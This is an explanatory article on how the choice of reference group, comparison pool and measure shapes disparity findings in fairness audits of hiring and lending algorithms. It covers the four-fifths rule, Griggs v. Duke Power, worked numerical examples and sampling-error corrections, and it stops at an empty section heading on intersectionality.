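# Choosing the Reference Group in Fairness Audits of Automated Decisions

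## What a fairness audit compares

A fairness audit of an automated decision system checks whether the system treats some groups of people worse than others. The auditor takes a set of people the system has made decisions about, groups them by a characteristic such as race or sex, computes a rate for each group and compares the rates. The gap between two rates is called a disparity. Hiring, lending and criminal justice are the usual settings, since a decision there can deny a person a job, a loan or their liberty.

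An automated decision system is software that makes such a decision or informs the person who makes it. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, lists several kinds in *Select Issues*, its 2023 guidance on hiring algorithms: résumé scanners that rank applications by keyword, chatbots that reject candidates who lack a stated requirement, and video software that evaluates facial expressions and speech. Some of these systems learn their criteria from past data, and others follow rules that a person wrote. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, remark that much of what vendors sell as artificial intelligence consists of statistical methods that have barely changed in decades. These differences in method matter little for an audit of outcomes, because the auditor works from who was assessed and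 what result each person received.

Who conducts a fairness audit varies by field. In hiring, a vendor may test its own product before selling it, and an employer may hire an outside auditor. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless the tools have had a bias audit within the past year. Academics sometimes review these audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected and analysed 116 that employers and vendors had published under the law. In lending, the auditor is often a regulator, whose examiners compare how a bank treats minority applicants with how it treats similar white applicants. The best-known audit in criminal justice came from journalists at ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, who in 2016 compared risk scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' later records.

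Auditors mostly group people by protected attributes, which are characteristics that decisions may not be based on under discrimination law. In US employment law these are race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, age (40 and over) and genetic information.

### Rates, ratios and errors

Suppose a lender tests a tool that predicts default. For a year it lends to everyone who applies, so that it later learns who repaid, and it runs the tool without acting on the predictions. The tool flags applicants it predicts will default, and in normal use the lender would refuse them. Two groups, A and B, each have 100 applicants.

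| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, tool would approve | 36 | 42 |
| Repaid, tool would refuse | 24 | 18 |
| Defaulted, tool would approve | 6 | 8 |
| Defaulted, tool would refuse | 34 | 32 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here approval. It is 42% for group A (36 plus 6, out of 100) and 50% for group B. An auditor can subtract A's rate from B's, which gives a difference of 8 percentage points, or divide A's rate by B's, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. Lenders call this the adverse impact ratio. Group B, whose rate is the denominator, is the reference group, or baseline. Group A is the focal group, whose treatment the auditor is measuring.

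The difference and the ratio can give quite different impressions. Rates of 98% and 90% are 8 points apart, with a ratio of 0.92. Rates of 10% and 2% are also 8 points apart, but their ratio is 0.20. When few people succeed, a ratio makes a small gap in points look very large. Whether that is misleading depends on what one thinks applicants are owed.

Selection rates do not show whether the tool was right, so the auditor needs error rates. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system flags. The tool would have refused 24 of the 60 people in group A who repaid (40%) and 18 of the 60 in group B (30%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the predicted outcome whom the system fails to flag. The tool would have missed 6 of the 40 defaulters in group A (15%) and 8 of the 40 in group B (20%). Creditworthy applicants are therefore more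 likely to be refused if they belong to group A, and future defaulters are more likely to be approved if they belong to group B. "Positive" means only that the system predicted the event it looks for. That is bad news for the applicant if the event is default and good news if it is success in a job, so a reader of an audit has to check which event the system predicts.

The lender could calculate these error rates only because it lent to everyone. Usually a refused borrower never gets to repay and a rejected candidate never does the job, so nobody can tell a correct refusal from a mistaken one. This is a large part of why hiring audits mostly compare selection rates.

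None of these measures alone settles whether a system is fair. Barocas and colleagues reduce the many formal definitions of fairness to essentially three, which are mutually exclusive, and warn that a system can satisfy any one of them and still be blatantly unfair. For example, a lender could have an impact ratio of exactly 1 while choosing carefully among group B's applicants and picking group A's at random.

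### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is prominent because of the legal doctrine of disparate impact, which goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. Agencies often use "adverse impact" as a synonym, but the term is more useful when it refers only to the gap in rates, which may or may not be justified.

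The station had 95 employees when the suit began, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four operating departments. In 1955 it began to require a high school education for initial assignment to any department except Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees seeking jobs outside Labor. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of all graduates.

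The Court of Appeals upheld these requirements because it found no discriminatory purpose in them. The Supreme Court left that finding in place but reversed the judgment. Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intent does not redeem tests that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to ability to do the job. Duke Power had to show that each requirement was manifestly related to the work, and it could not. It had adopted both without meaningfully studying how they related to job performance, and white employees hired before the diploma rule were still performing well and winning promotion. Burger added that the Act does not entitle anyone to a job because of minority status, and that employers may use any tests that "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract."

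This reasoning applies to any kind of test. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, applies it to software that scores résumés, where the issue is still whether the screen measures what the job requires. Under the EEOC's guidance on algorithms, an employer may be liable for a tool designed by a vendor, even if the vendor wrongly assured the employer that the tool had no such effect.

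In *Griggs*, the Court referred to a "substantially higher rate" of disqualification but did not say how large the gap had to be. The EEOC (1978) and other federal agencies set a threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies divide each racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and they generally treat a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The reference group is therefore the group with the highest selection rate, and it can change from one job to the next.

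In an example from the EEOC's guidance, an algorithm scores a personality test taken by 80 White and 40 Black applicants. Forty-eight of the White applicants (60%) and 12 of the Black applicants (30%) advance. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.5, well below the four-fifths threshold. Gerchick and colleagues use a closer case, in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio is exactly 0.8. The Guidelines treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact and a ratio above it as generally not evidence, but they don't cover a ratio of exactly four-fifths.

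The EEOC included exceptions in both directions in the same paragraph as the rule. A ratio above 0.8 can still amount to adverse impact if the gap is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged members of one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made a group's applicants unlike its usual ones. If an employer keeps no data and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

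For these reasons the EEOC calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", useful for drawing a first inference and prompting auditors to gather more information. Gerchick and colleagues point out that it is not the legal standard for discrimination, although it has shaped hiring audits more widely than its status would suggest. After a finding of adverse impact, the employer may show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The EEOC has written that an employer that offers no justification will probably lose. If the employer does justify the practice, the challenger can still win by showing that another available practice would serve the employer's purposes with less harm to the group. A practice can therefore be lawful with a ratio of 0.5 or be successfully challenged with a ratio of 0.85. The Justice Department has since concluded that the Guidelines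 are unconstitutional and the EEOC plans to rescind them, but disparate impact remains in Title VII, where Congress codified it in 1991, as the National Law Review noted in *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

### Three choices behind one number

An auditor of the lender's tool might report that it selects group A at 84% of the rate of group B. This figure depends both on the tool and on the auditor's decisions about who belongs to group A, which group to use as the baseline, and which applicants to count. Changing any of these decisions would change what the figure measures.

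Auditors must sort people into groups before they can compare rates. In its Guidelines, the EEOC asks employers to keep records by sex and for five racial and ethnic groups: Black, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white. People of Spanish origin or culture count as Hispanic regardless of race. The Guidelines do not cover age or disability, and their list contains no intersectional groups, meaning groups defined by two or more attributes together. The EEOC recognises such groups in later guidance, giving Asian women as its example. Dividing groups more finely can reveal differences that an overall rate hides. Suppose the lender's group A consists of 50 men, of whom the tool approves 28, and 50 women, of whom it approves 14. Group A's overall approval rate is 84% of group B's, but the rate for its women is 56% of group B's and the rate for its men is 112%.

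The choice of reference group matters mainly when an audit compares more than two groups. Say that group C also has 100 applicants and the tool approves 60 of them. Under the four-fifths rule, group C becomes the baseline, and group A's approval rate falls from 84% of the reference rate to 70%, below the 80% threshold, even though the tool treats group A no differently. With only two groups, the one with the lower rate can only be compared with the other, and the worked examples in the EEOC's guidance and in *Auditing the Audits* both have two. The guidance is looser than the Guidelines, because in it the EEOC describes the comparison as one between a group and "another group" without saying which. An auditor can also fix the reference group in advance, as lending examiners do when they treat white applicants as the control group.

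An audit also has a comparison pool, the set of people over whom the auditor computes the rates. Suppose the lender offers two loans, one easy to get and one hard. Of group A's applicants, 55 want the easy loan and 45 the hard one; for group B the numbers are 75 and 25. The tool approves 60% of each group for the easy loan and 20% of each group for the hard one, which produces the 42 and 50 approvals in the table. The impact ratio is 100% within each loan and 84% when the auditor pools the two. The pooled figure is still correct, and if the lender's staff had steered members of group A towards the hard loan, the auditor would see the effect in that figure but not in the separate ratios for each loan.

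The EEOC's Guidelines start from the total selection process for a job. If that shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually examine the individual steps, so a test that screens out one group disproportionately can go unexamined if a later interview offsets the disparity. When a job has too few applicants for a reliable selection rate, the Guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

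In *Griggs* the Supreme Court relied on figures from outside the company. For the diploma requirement it cited the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had completed high school. For the tests it cited an EEOC decision in another case, where 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers had passed a battery that included the two tests Duke Power used. The impact ratios are about 0.35 for the diploma and 0.10 for the tests. Neither pool consisted of people seeking work or promotion at the Draper station, but the station had only 14 Black employees, too few for its own records to give a reliable rate.

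## How the reported disparity changes with the reference group

Suppose a hiring tool has screened 2,000 applicants for one job and selected 982 of them.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Black | 300 | 126 | 42% |
| Hispanic | 300 | 135 | 45% |
| Asian | 380 | 209 | 55% |
| Pacific Islander | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All applicants | 2,000 | 982 | 49.1% |

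Twenty people are too few to give a reliable rate, but the calculations here treat every rate as exact. Even without sampling error, the impact ratio for Black applicants ranges from 0.70 to 0.86, depending on which of the usual rules the auditor uses to choose the reference group.

### The rules and their formulas

Let $r_k$ be the selection rate of group $k$ and $n_k$ the number of applicants in it, and let $g$ be the focal group. The impact ratio divides $r_g$ by a reference rate, which depends on the rule for choosing the reference group.

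| Reference | Formula for the reference rate | Rate | Black impact ratio | Groups below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historically favoured group (White) | $r_{White}$ | 50% | 0.84 | None |
| Another fixed group (Asian) | $r_{Asian}$ | 55% | 0.76 | Black |
| Largest group (White) | $r_k$ for the largest $n_k$ | 50% | 0.84 | None |
| Group with the highest rate (Pacific Islander) | $\max_k r_k$ | 60% | 0.70 | Black, Hispanic |
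| Overall average | $\bar r = \sum_k n_k r_k / \sum_k n_k$ | 49.1% | 0.86 | None |
| Everyone outside the focal group | $r_{-g} = \sum_{k \neq g} n_k r_k / \sum_{k \neq g} n_k$ | 50.4% | 0.83 | None |

An auditor can also measure the widest gap between any two groups, either as a difference, $\max_k r_k - \min_k r_k$, or as a ratio, $\min_k r_k / \max_k r_k$. Here the widest gap is between Pacific Islander and Black applicants, with a difference of 18 percentage points and a ratio of 0.70.

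When the reference is the group with the highest selection rate, the four-fifths minimum is 48%. The tool selected 126 of the 300 Black applicants, 18 fewer than the 144 needed to meet it. When the reference is White applicants, the minimum falls to 40%, and the tool could have rejected six more Black applicants and still met it. The EEOC's Guidelines specify the group with the highest rate, so an auditor who keeps the 0.8 threshold but uses a lower reference rate applies a more lenient test than the agencies wrote.

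*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes the four-fifths rule as a comparison with the highest group's rate, but its formula divides the disadvantaged group's rate by the privileged group's. A result below 0.80 fails the rule. The formula allows only two groups, the privileged group and everyone else. In the five-group example, it gives 0.96 when White applicants are the privileged group, while the rule as the paper describes it gives 0.70 for Black applicants.

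White applicants appear twice in the table because they are both the historically favoured group and the largest. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a paper on an open-source audit toolkit, lists these as separate ways to choose a reference group, though analysts may have both in mind. *Harnessing Data to Assess Equity of Care by Race, Ethnicity and Language*, a study of medical care, used non-Hispanic White patients as the reference because they were the most advantaged group and were likely to be the largest. The two rules give different reference groups when another group outnumbers White applicants. If 3,000 Hispanic people had applied for the job instead of 300, and the tool had still selected 45% of them, they would be the largest group, and the Black impact ratio with them as the reference would be 0.93.

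The choice of reference can change the direction of a disparity as well as its size. Keppel, Pamuk and Lynch (2005), in *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities*, a monograph from the US National Center for Health Statistics, illustrate this with infant deaths per 1,000 births in 2000. The rate for infants of Hispanic mothers was 5.6, which was 0.1 below the rate for non-Hispanic white mothers and 1.3 below the rate for the whole population, but 0.7 above the best group's rate and 1.1 above the government's target for 2010. Keppel and colleagues don't recommend one reference for every situation. They ask analysts to state which reference they use and why. When only two groups are compared, they recommend using the group with the better rate as the reference.

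The monograph describes how the different references behave. If the best-performing group is the reference, every disparity is in the same direction, which makes the results easy to read. But that group can change from year to year or place to place, and it may be very small. The overall average is more stable and is the same whether the analyst divides the population by race or by sex. It can still change when no group's rate has changed, because the groups' shares of the population have. The monograph also considers the plain mean of the group rates, which counts every group equally whatever its size. In the hiring example this mean is 50.4%, and the 20 Pacific Islander applicants affect it as much as the 1,000 White applicants.

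An auditor comparing many groups may want one number to summarize the disparities among them. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) collect the summaries that researchers and software use, including the widest gap between any two groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the widest gap to extend two-group measures to more groups, such as Black men, white men, Black women and white women. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) describes another approach, max-gap fairness, which reports the largest distance between any group and the average.

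In the hiring example, the largest distance from the overall average is 10.9 points, for Pacific Islander applicants, whom the tool selected most often. Black applicants are 7.1 points below the average. A reader who saw only the 10.9-point figure would learn nothing about Black applicants, and might assume that it described a group the tool had treated badly. The widest gap between any two groups always includes the worst-treated group, but the two groups can change from one audit to the next. An analyst can avoid this by naming the two groups in advance. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods to Construct Confidence Intervals and Fiducial Intervals*, which deals with health statistics, calls the resulting figure a pair difference, and the gap between the best and worst groups a range difference.

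### Why the average understates a large group's gap

The overall average includes the focal group, so a group with a low rate pulls down the benchmark that the auditor uses to judge it. The size of the effect follows from the definition of the average. Let $s_g$ be the focal group's share of all applicants. The average is then

$$\bar r = s_g r_g + (1 - s_g)\, r_{-g}$$

Subtracting this from the focal group's rate gives

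$$r_g - \bar r = (1 - s_g)\, r_g - (1 - s_g)\, r_{-g} = (1 - s_g)(r_g - r_{-g})$$

A group's gap from the overall average equals its gap from everyone else multiplied by the share of applicants outside the group. Black applicants make up 15% of the pool, so their gap from the average (7.1 points) is 85% of their gap from everyone else (8.4 points). White applicants make up half the pool, so their gap from the average is half their gap from everyone else.

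Comparing a group with the overall average understates the disparity much more when the group makes up most of the pool. If 800 of 1,000 applicants are Black, and the tool selects 42% of them and 60% of the other 200, the average selection rate is 45.6%. Black applicants are 18 percentage points behind everyone else, with an impact ratio of 0.70, but only 3.6 points behind the average, with an impact ratio of 0.92. For a group with 80% of the applicants, the impact ratio against the average falls below 0.8 only if the group's selection rate is less than about 44% of everyone else's.

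Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, use each group's gap from the average to decide where to divide people by skin tone. They look for the division that maximises the variance of these gaps, weighting each group by its size. For two groups, they prove that this variance equals $\pi(1-\pi)D^2$, where $\pi$ is one group's share and $D$ is the difference between the two groups' rates. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is largest when the groups are equal in size and close to zero when one of them is tiny. Shilova and colleagues want this weighting because it favours divisions that affect many people. It would not suit an auditor who is worried about a small group, because the variance can be close to zero however badly that group fares.

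Comparing the focal group with everyone else removes it from its own benchmark, but the benchmark still mixes groups with different selection rates. For Black applicants, it combines Hispanic applicants, whose rate is 45%, with Pacific Islander applicants, whose rate is 60%. The benchmark also changes with the focal group, so a group with a lower selection rate can have a higher ratio. Suppose one group of 900 applicants has a selection rate of 50%, and two groups of 50 have rates of 52% and 20%. Compared with everyone else, the 50% group has a ratio of 1.39 and the 52% group has a ratio of 1.07, because the 20% group makes up half of the large group's benchmark.

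### What a new reference leaves unchanged

This reversal cannot happen when the auditor compares every group with the same benchmark. Moving from reference $a$ to reference $b$ multiplies every ratio by the same constant:

$$\frac{r_g}{r_b} = \frac{r_g}{r_a} \times \frac{r_a}{r_b}$$

Replacing White applicants with Pacific Islander applicants as the reference multiplies each ratio by 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. The Black ratio falls from 0.84 to 0.70, the Hispanic ratio from 0.90 to 0.75 and the Asian ratio from 1.10 to 0.92. The order of the groups stays the same. Differences also preserve this order, but they all shift by a constant, here 10 points.

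If an auditor publishes every group's selection rate and number of applicants, the choice of reference group loses no information, because readers can compute any comparison they prefer. If the auditor instead publishes only each group's ratio to White applicants, readers can still work out the ratio between any two groups. For example, dividing the Black–White ratio (0.84) by the Pacific Islander–White ratio (1.20) gives a Black–Pacific Islander ratio of 0.70. But readers need the selection rates to calculate differences or compare rejection rates, and they need the counts to merge groups or test for statistical significance. If the auditor publishes only the Black–White ratio, readers can't make any of these calculations.

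The choice of reference group changes which comparisons the auditor reports, tests and flags. Five groups make ten pairs, and three of those pairs have ratios below 0.8: Black and Asian (0.76), Black and Pacific Islander (0.70), and Hispanic and Pacific Islander (0.75). None of the three includes White applicants, so an auditor who compares each group with White applicants reports four of the ten pairs and flags none. An auditor who uses the group with the highest rate as the reference also reports only four pairs, but flags every group that falls below 0.8 against any other, because each group's ratio is lowest against the group with the highest rate.

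A fixed reference group is also never tested itself, because its ratio is 1 by definition. When White applicants are the reference, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants have ratios of 1.10 and 1.20. If the tool had selected 400 White applicants instead of 500, the ratio for Black applicants would have risen from 0.84 to 1.05, although their selection rate had not changed, and no group would have been below 0.8. An auditor who looked only for low ratios would have missed that the tool selected White applicants at 73% of the Asian rate and 67% of the Pacific Islander rate.

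Saleiro and colleagues partly address the problem by also setting an upper limit. With a threshold of 0.8, they treat ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 as fair. The upper limit is 1/0.8, so if one group's rate is less than four-fifths of another's, the pair fails whichever of the two is the reference. In the altered example, the auditor would flag both the Asian and Pacific Islander ratios, which would be 1.38 and 1.50. But the upper limit only helps with pairs that include the reference group. In the original example, with White applicants as the reference, every group is still within the limits.

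The same paper also suggests a rule of using the group with the lowest value of the measured quantity as the reference. This makes sense for harms. For example, the group with the lowest false positive rate is the one the system wrongly flags least often. For job selection, the rule would make Black applicants the reference, and every other group would have a ratio above 1.

### Merging groups

If the auditor merges all the non-White applicants into one group, that group's selection rate is 48.2% (482 of 1,000). Its impact ratio against White applicants is 0.96, which looks close to equality because the high Asian and Pacific Islander rates offset the low Black and Hispanic ones.

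A merged group's selection rate is the average of its member groups' rates, weighted by size, so it always falls between the lowest and the highest. If the merged group's ratio to an outside reference group is below 0.8, at least one member group's ratio must be too. But a member group can be below 0.8 when the merged group is not, so a passing merged ratio is little evidence about the member groups. The merged ratio also depends on how many people from each group apply. If twice as many Asian applicants had applied and the tool had selected the same 55% of them, the merged ratio would be 1.00, even though the selection rate for Black applicants would be unchanged.

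Merging groups can also change the reference. In its Guidelines, the EEOC counts Pacific Islanders as Asian for record-keeping. In the example, the combined group has the highest rate, 55.25%, and becomes the reference. The Black ratio is then 0.76, still below the threshold, but the Hispanic ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.81, which is above it. Leaving Pacific Islander applicants out has almost the same effect. According to DCI Consulting, a consultancy that advises employers, the comparison under the Guidelines covers groups that make up at least 2% of the labour or applicant pool, and Pacific Islanders are 1% of the example's pool. Without them, Asian applicants are the reference and the Hispanic ratio is 0.82. The finding against the tool for Hispanic applicants therefore depends on whether the auditor treats the 20 Pacific Islander applicants as a separate group.

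These effects also occur with real data. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites work by Simson and colleagues in which different ways of combining groups, excluding people and choosing subsets produced different fairness scores from the same predictions. Shilova and colleagues found something similar in a model that classified photographs of faces. When they used the usual cut-off between light and dark skin, both groups' rates were close to the overall rate, and an auditor might have concluded that the model did not discriminate by skin tone. When they chose the cut-off to reveal differences in the model's results, they found a group with markedly worse results. A second set of photographs produced nearly the same division, so it was probably not an accident of the first set.

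### Differences, ratios and rejections

As long as the reference stays the same, differences and ratios put the groups in the same order. They can disagree when an auditor compares two tools, two employers or two years. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, show how they are related. For two rates,

$$1 - \text{ratio} = \frac{\text{difference}}{\text{larger rate}}$$

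where the ratio is the smaller rate divided by the larger. The Black and White selection rates differ by 8 points, and dividing by 50% gives a shortfall of 16%, hence the ratio of 0.84.

Yeh and colleagues asked five teams of fairness researchers why they had used differences rather than ratios, and all five said they had followed earlier papers. Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. Since no rate can exceed 1, two groups with a ratio of at least 0.8 cannot be more than 20 percentage points apart, but two groups with a small difference can still have a ratio far from 1. In their example, a tool wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as high-risk. The difference is one percentage point, but Black defendants are twice as likely to be mislabeled.

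The trouble with this recommendation is that the ratio depends on whether the auditor counts an outcome or its opposite. The same tool does not flag 98% of the Black defendants who will not reoffend and 99% of the white ones, a ratio of 0.99. In hiring, suppose a tool selects 98% of one group and 96% of another. The impact ratio is 0.98, well above four-fifths, but the second group's rejection rate is 4%, twice the first group's 2%. The difference between the groups is 2 percentage points for either outcome.

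Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, argues that this pattern is systematic. In one of his examples, 80% of an advantaged group and 63% of a disadvantaged group pass a test, so the impact ratio is 0.79, just below the threshold. When the employer lowers the pass mark, the pass rates rise to 95% and 87%. The impact ratio rises to 0.92 and the gap falls from 17 to 8 percentage points, but the disadvantaged group's failure rate goes from 1.85 to 2.60 times the other group's. An employer could present the lower pass mark as a remedy, a critic could say it worsened the disparity, and both would have correct figures. *Measuring health disparities* describes the same conflict in disease rates, where the gap in percentage points can shrink while the relative gap grows.

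According to Scanlan, lawyers usually compare groups' success rates in hiring cases and their refusal rates in lending cases. He uses four hypothetical employers to illustrate the effect this choice can have. His hire ratios divide the advantaged group's rate by the disadvantaged group's rate; the table shows their inverses, which are impact ratios.

| Employer | Advantaged group hired | Disadvantaged group hired | Impact ratio | Rejection ratio | Difference in points |
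|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 9% | 0.45 | 1.14 | 11.0 |
| B | 40% | 22.6% | 0.57 | 1.29 | 17.4 |
| C | 70% | 51% | 0.73 | 1.63 | 19.0 |
| D | 80% | 63.4% | 0.79 | 1.83 | 16.6 |

Employer A is the worst by impact ratio and the best by rejection ratio, while C is the worst by the difference in points. Scanlan generated all four rows from the same two bell curves, with averages half a standard deviation apart, and changed only the cut-off for being hired. He concludes that any measure that ranks these employers is flawed, and that an analyst should estimate the distance between the curves instead.

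That conclusion follows if the aim is to find out how strongly something is holding one group back, and if the curves are bell-shaped, which Scanlan admits one can rarely be sure of. It is less convincing as an account of what happens to applicants. Members of the disadvantaged group are less than half as likely as members of the other group to get the job at employer A, and about four-fifths as likely at employer D. That difference matters to someone looking for work, even if the same two curves underlie both employers' results.

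## Sampling error and audits of many groups

In the five-group hiring example, Pacific Islander applicants are the reference group under the four-fifths rule because they have the highest selection rate, 60% (12 of 20). If the tool had selected one fewer, their rate would have been 55%, the same as the Asian rate. The Hispanic impact ratio would then have been 0.82 instead of 0.75, and the auditor would not have found adverse impact against the 300 Hispanic applicants.

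An auditor usually wants to know how a tool treats a group in general, and the applicants on file are only a sample. The standard error measures how far a sample's rate typically falls from the true rate by chance. For a rate $r$ in a group of $n$ people, it is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. This is 11 percentage points for the Pacific Islander applicants and 1.6 points for the 1,000 White applicants.

### Why the highest rate is partly luck

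A group's observed rate is its true rate plus a chance error. An auditor who picks the group with the highest observed rate tends to pick one whose error was positive, so the reference rate is too high on average and the impact ratios are too low.

Suppose a tool treats 14 groups identically. Each group has 100 applicants and a true selection rate of 50%, so each observed rate has a standard error of 5 points. The largest and smallest of 14 random draws from a bell curve differ by about 3.4 standard errors on average. The auditor should therefore expect a gap of about 17 points between the top and bottom groups, with rates near 58.5% and 41.5%. The worst impact ratio would then be about 0.71 with no real disparity. The expected gap grows with the number of groups.

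| Groups of 100, all with a true rate of 50% | Expected gap between top and bottom | Approximate worst impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points | 0.89 |
| 5 | 11.6 points | 0.79 |
| 14 | 17.0 points | 0.71 |
| 50 | 22.5 points | 0.63 |

With 14 groups, more than nine in ten such audits would produce at least one ratio below 0.8. If each group had 1,000 applicants, the expected gap would fall to 5.4 points and the worst ratio would rise to about 0.90.

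When groups differ in size, the smallest are the most likely to have the highest or lowest rates, because their rates vary most by chance. New York lets hiring auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This reduces the problem, but then nobody checks how the tool treats people in those groups. An auditor with enough data could instead use half of the applicants to choose the reference group and the other half to compute the ratios. Any luck that gave the group the highest rate in the first half would not carry over to the second.

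Lum and colleagues found the same upward bias in every measure they collected for summarizing disparity across many groups, including the widest gap, the largest distance from the average and the variance. When they divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, each measure overstated the true disparity on average, and the overstatement grew as the number of groups rose and each group got smaller. An auditor who sorted the same people into 15 age bands and then into 40 languages would therefore tend to report more disparity by language, even if the true disparities were equal.

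For the variance, they could calculate the bias exactly. If $K$ groups have standard errors $\sigma_k$, then on average

$$\text{observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

In the example with 14 groups, each $\sigma_k^2$ is 0.0025, so the auditor should expect an observed variance of 0.0025 when the true variance is zero. To correct for this, the auditor estimates the last term from the data and subtracts it from the observed variance, setting any negative result to zero.

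An interval around the corrected figure requires a further correction. Analysts often compute the interval with the bootstrap, redrawing a sample of the same size from the data many times to see how much the result varies. Each redraw adds chance error to the error already in the data, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much and call the result the double-corrected estimator. They tested it on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups, where a 95% interval should contain the true variance in about 95% of runs. When all the groups had equal true rates, the uncorrected and singly corrected intervals never contained it, and the double-corrected ones did in over 99% of runs. When the true rates differed, the uncorrected intervals contained it in 10% to 15% of runs, the singly corrected in 60% to 68%, and the double-corrected in 93% to 95%.

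The correction can change a conclusion on real data. One model predicts from 1994 census records whether someone earns over $50,000. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences by race and by age in the share of high earners the model identified, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. This is weak evidence of equality, since the smallest age band had only about 15 people in the test data.

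The formula works for the variance, but Lum and colleagues give no equivalent formula for the impact ratio against the group with the highest rate, which the four-fifths rule uses. The variance also doesn't show which group fares badly.

### Intervals, tests and a chosen comparator

Standard statistics are enough to compare two groups named in advance. In *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang gives the example of a system that selects 12 of 40 people in one group and 80 of 200 in another. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, an impact ratio of 0.75. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 26 percentage points against the smaller group to 6 in its favour, so an auditor cannot rule out either equal rates or a large disparity. Wang advises collecting more evidence and, if the potential harm is serious, considering precautions in the meantime.

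Wang also warns against drawing a separate interval for each group and checking whether they overlap. In the five-group hiring example, the 95% interval is 46.9% to 53.1% for White applicants and 36.4% to 47.6% for Black applicants. These overlap, yet the interval for the 8-point gap is 1.6 to 14.4 points, which excludes zero. The overlap check in effect uses $a + b$ as the standard error of the gap, where $a$ and $b$ are the two groups' standard errors, but the actual standard error is $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, which is always smaller.

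Significance tests and the four-fifths rule can give opposite results. The Black–White ratio is 0.84, above the rule's 0.80 threshold, but the gap is statistically significant. The Black–Pacific Islander ratio is 0.70, well below the threshold, but the interval for that 18-point gap runs from −4 to 40 points, which includes zero.

A significance test calculates the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were zero. An auditor who calls a gap significant when the p-value is below 0.05 will raise a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where no disparity exists. The 5% figure holds only if the auditor chose the two groups without looking at their rates.

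In the example with 14 identical groups, a gap between two groups has a standard error of 7.1 points, so any gap above 13.9 points is significant under the ordinary test. The expected gap between the top and bottom groups is 17 points. An auditor who picks those two groups from the data and tests them will find a significant disparity about 80% of the time, because picking them in effect searches all 91 possible pairs. To keep the chance of a false alarm near 5%, the auditor needs a threshold of about 24 points.

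### Correcting for many tests

The same difficulty arises whenever an audit includes many tests, even if the auditor reports every one. Wang points out that 100 independent tests at the 5% level will yield about five false positives if no disparity exists. With 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 51%.

Statisticians have two standard aims here, which are to limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of making any false finding, or the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection with a little more power. It compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, the next with the significance level divided by one test fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above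 its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ at which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, where $q$ is the tolerated share of false findings, and accepts the first $k$ findings.

If five tests have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30, and the significance level and $q$ are both 0.05, four gaps are significant without correction. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01, so only one gap passes. Holm's first three thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so two gaps pass and the third fails. Four pass under Benjamini–Hochberg.

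Every correction reduces an audit's ability to detect real disparities, especially for small groups, whose disparities were already hard to establish. An auditor who tests 50 groups may be unable to prove that the one badly treated group is treated badly. Wang therefore suggests naming a few primary comparisons before seeing the results, correcting for those, and treating all others as exploratory until new data confirm them.

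### The intersectionality problem

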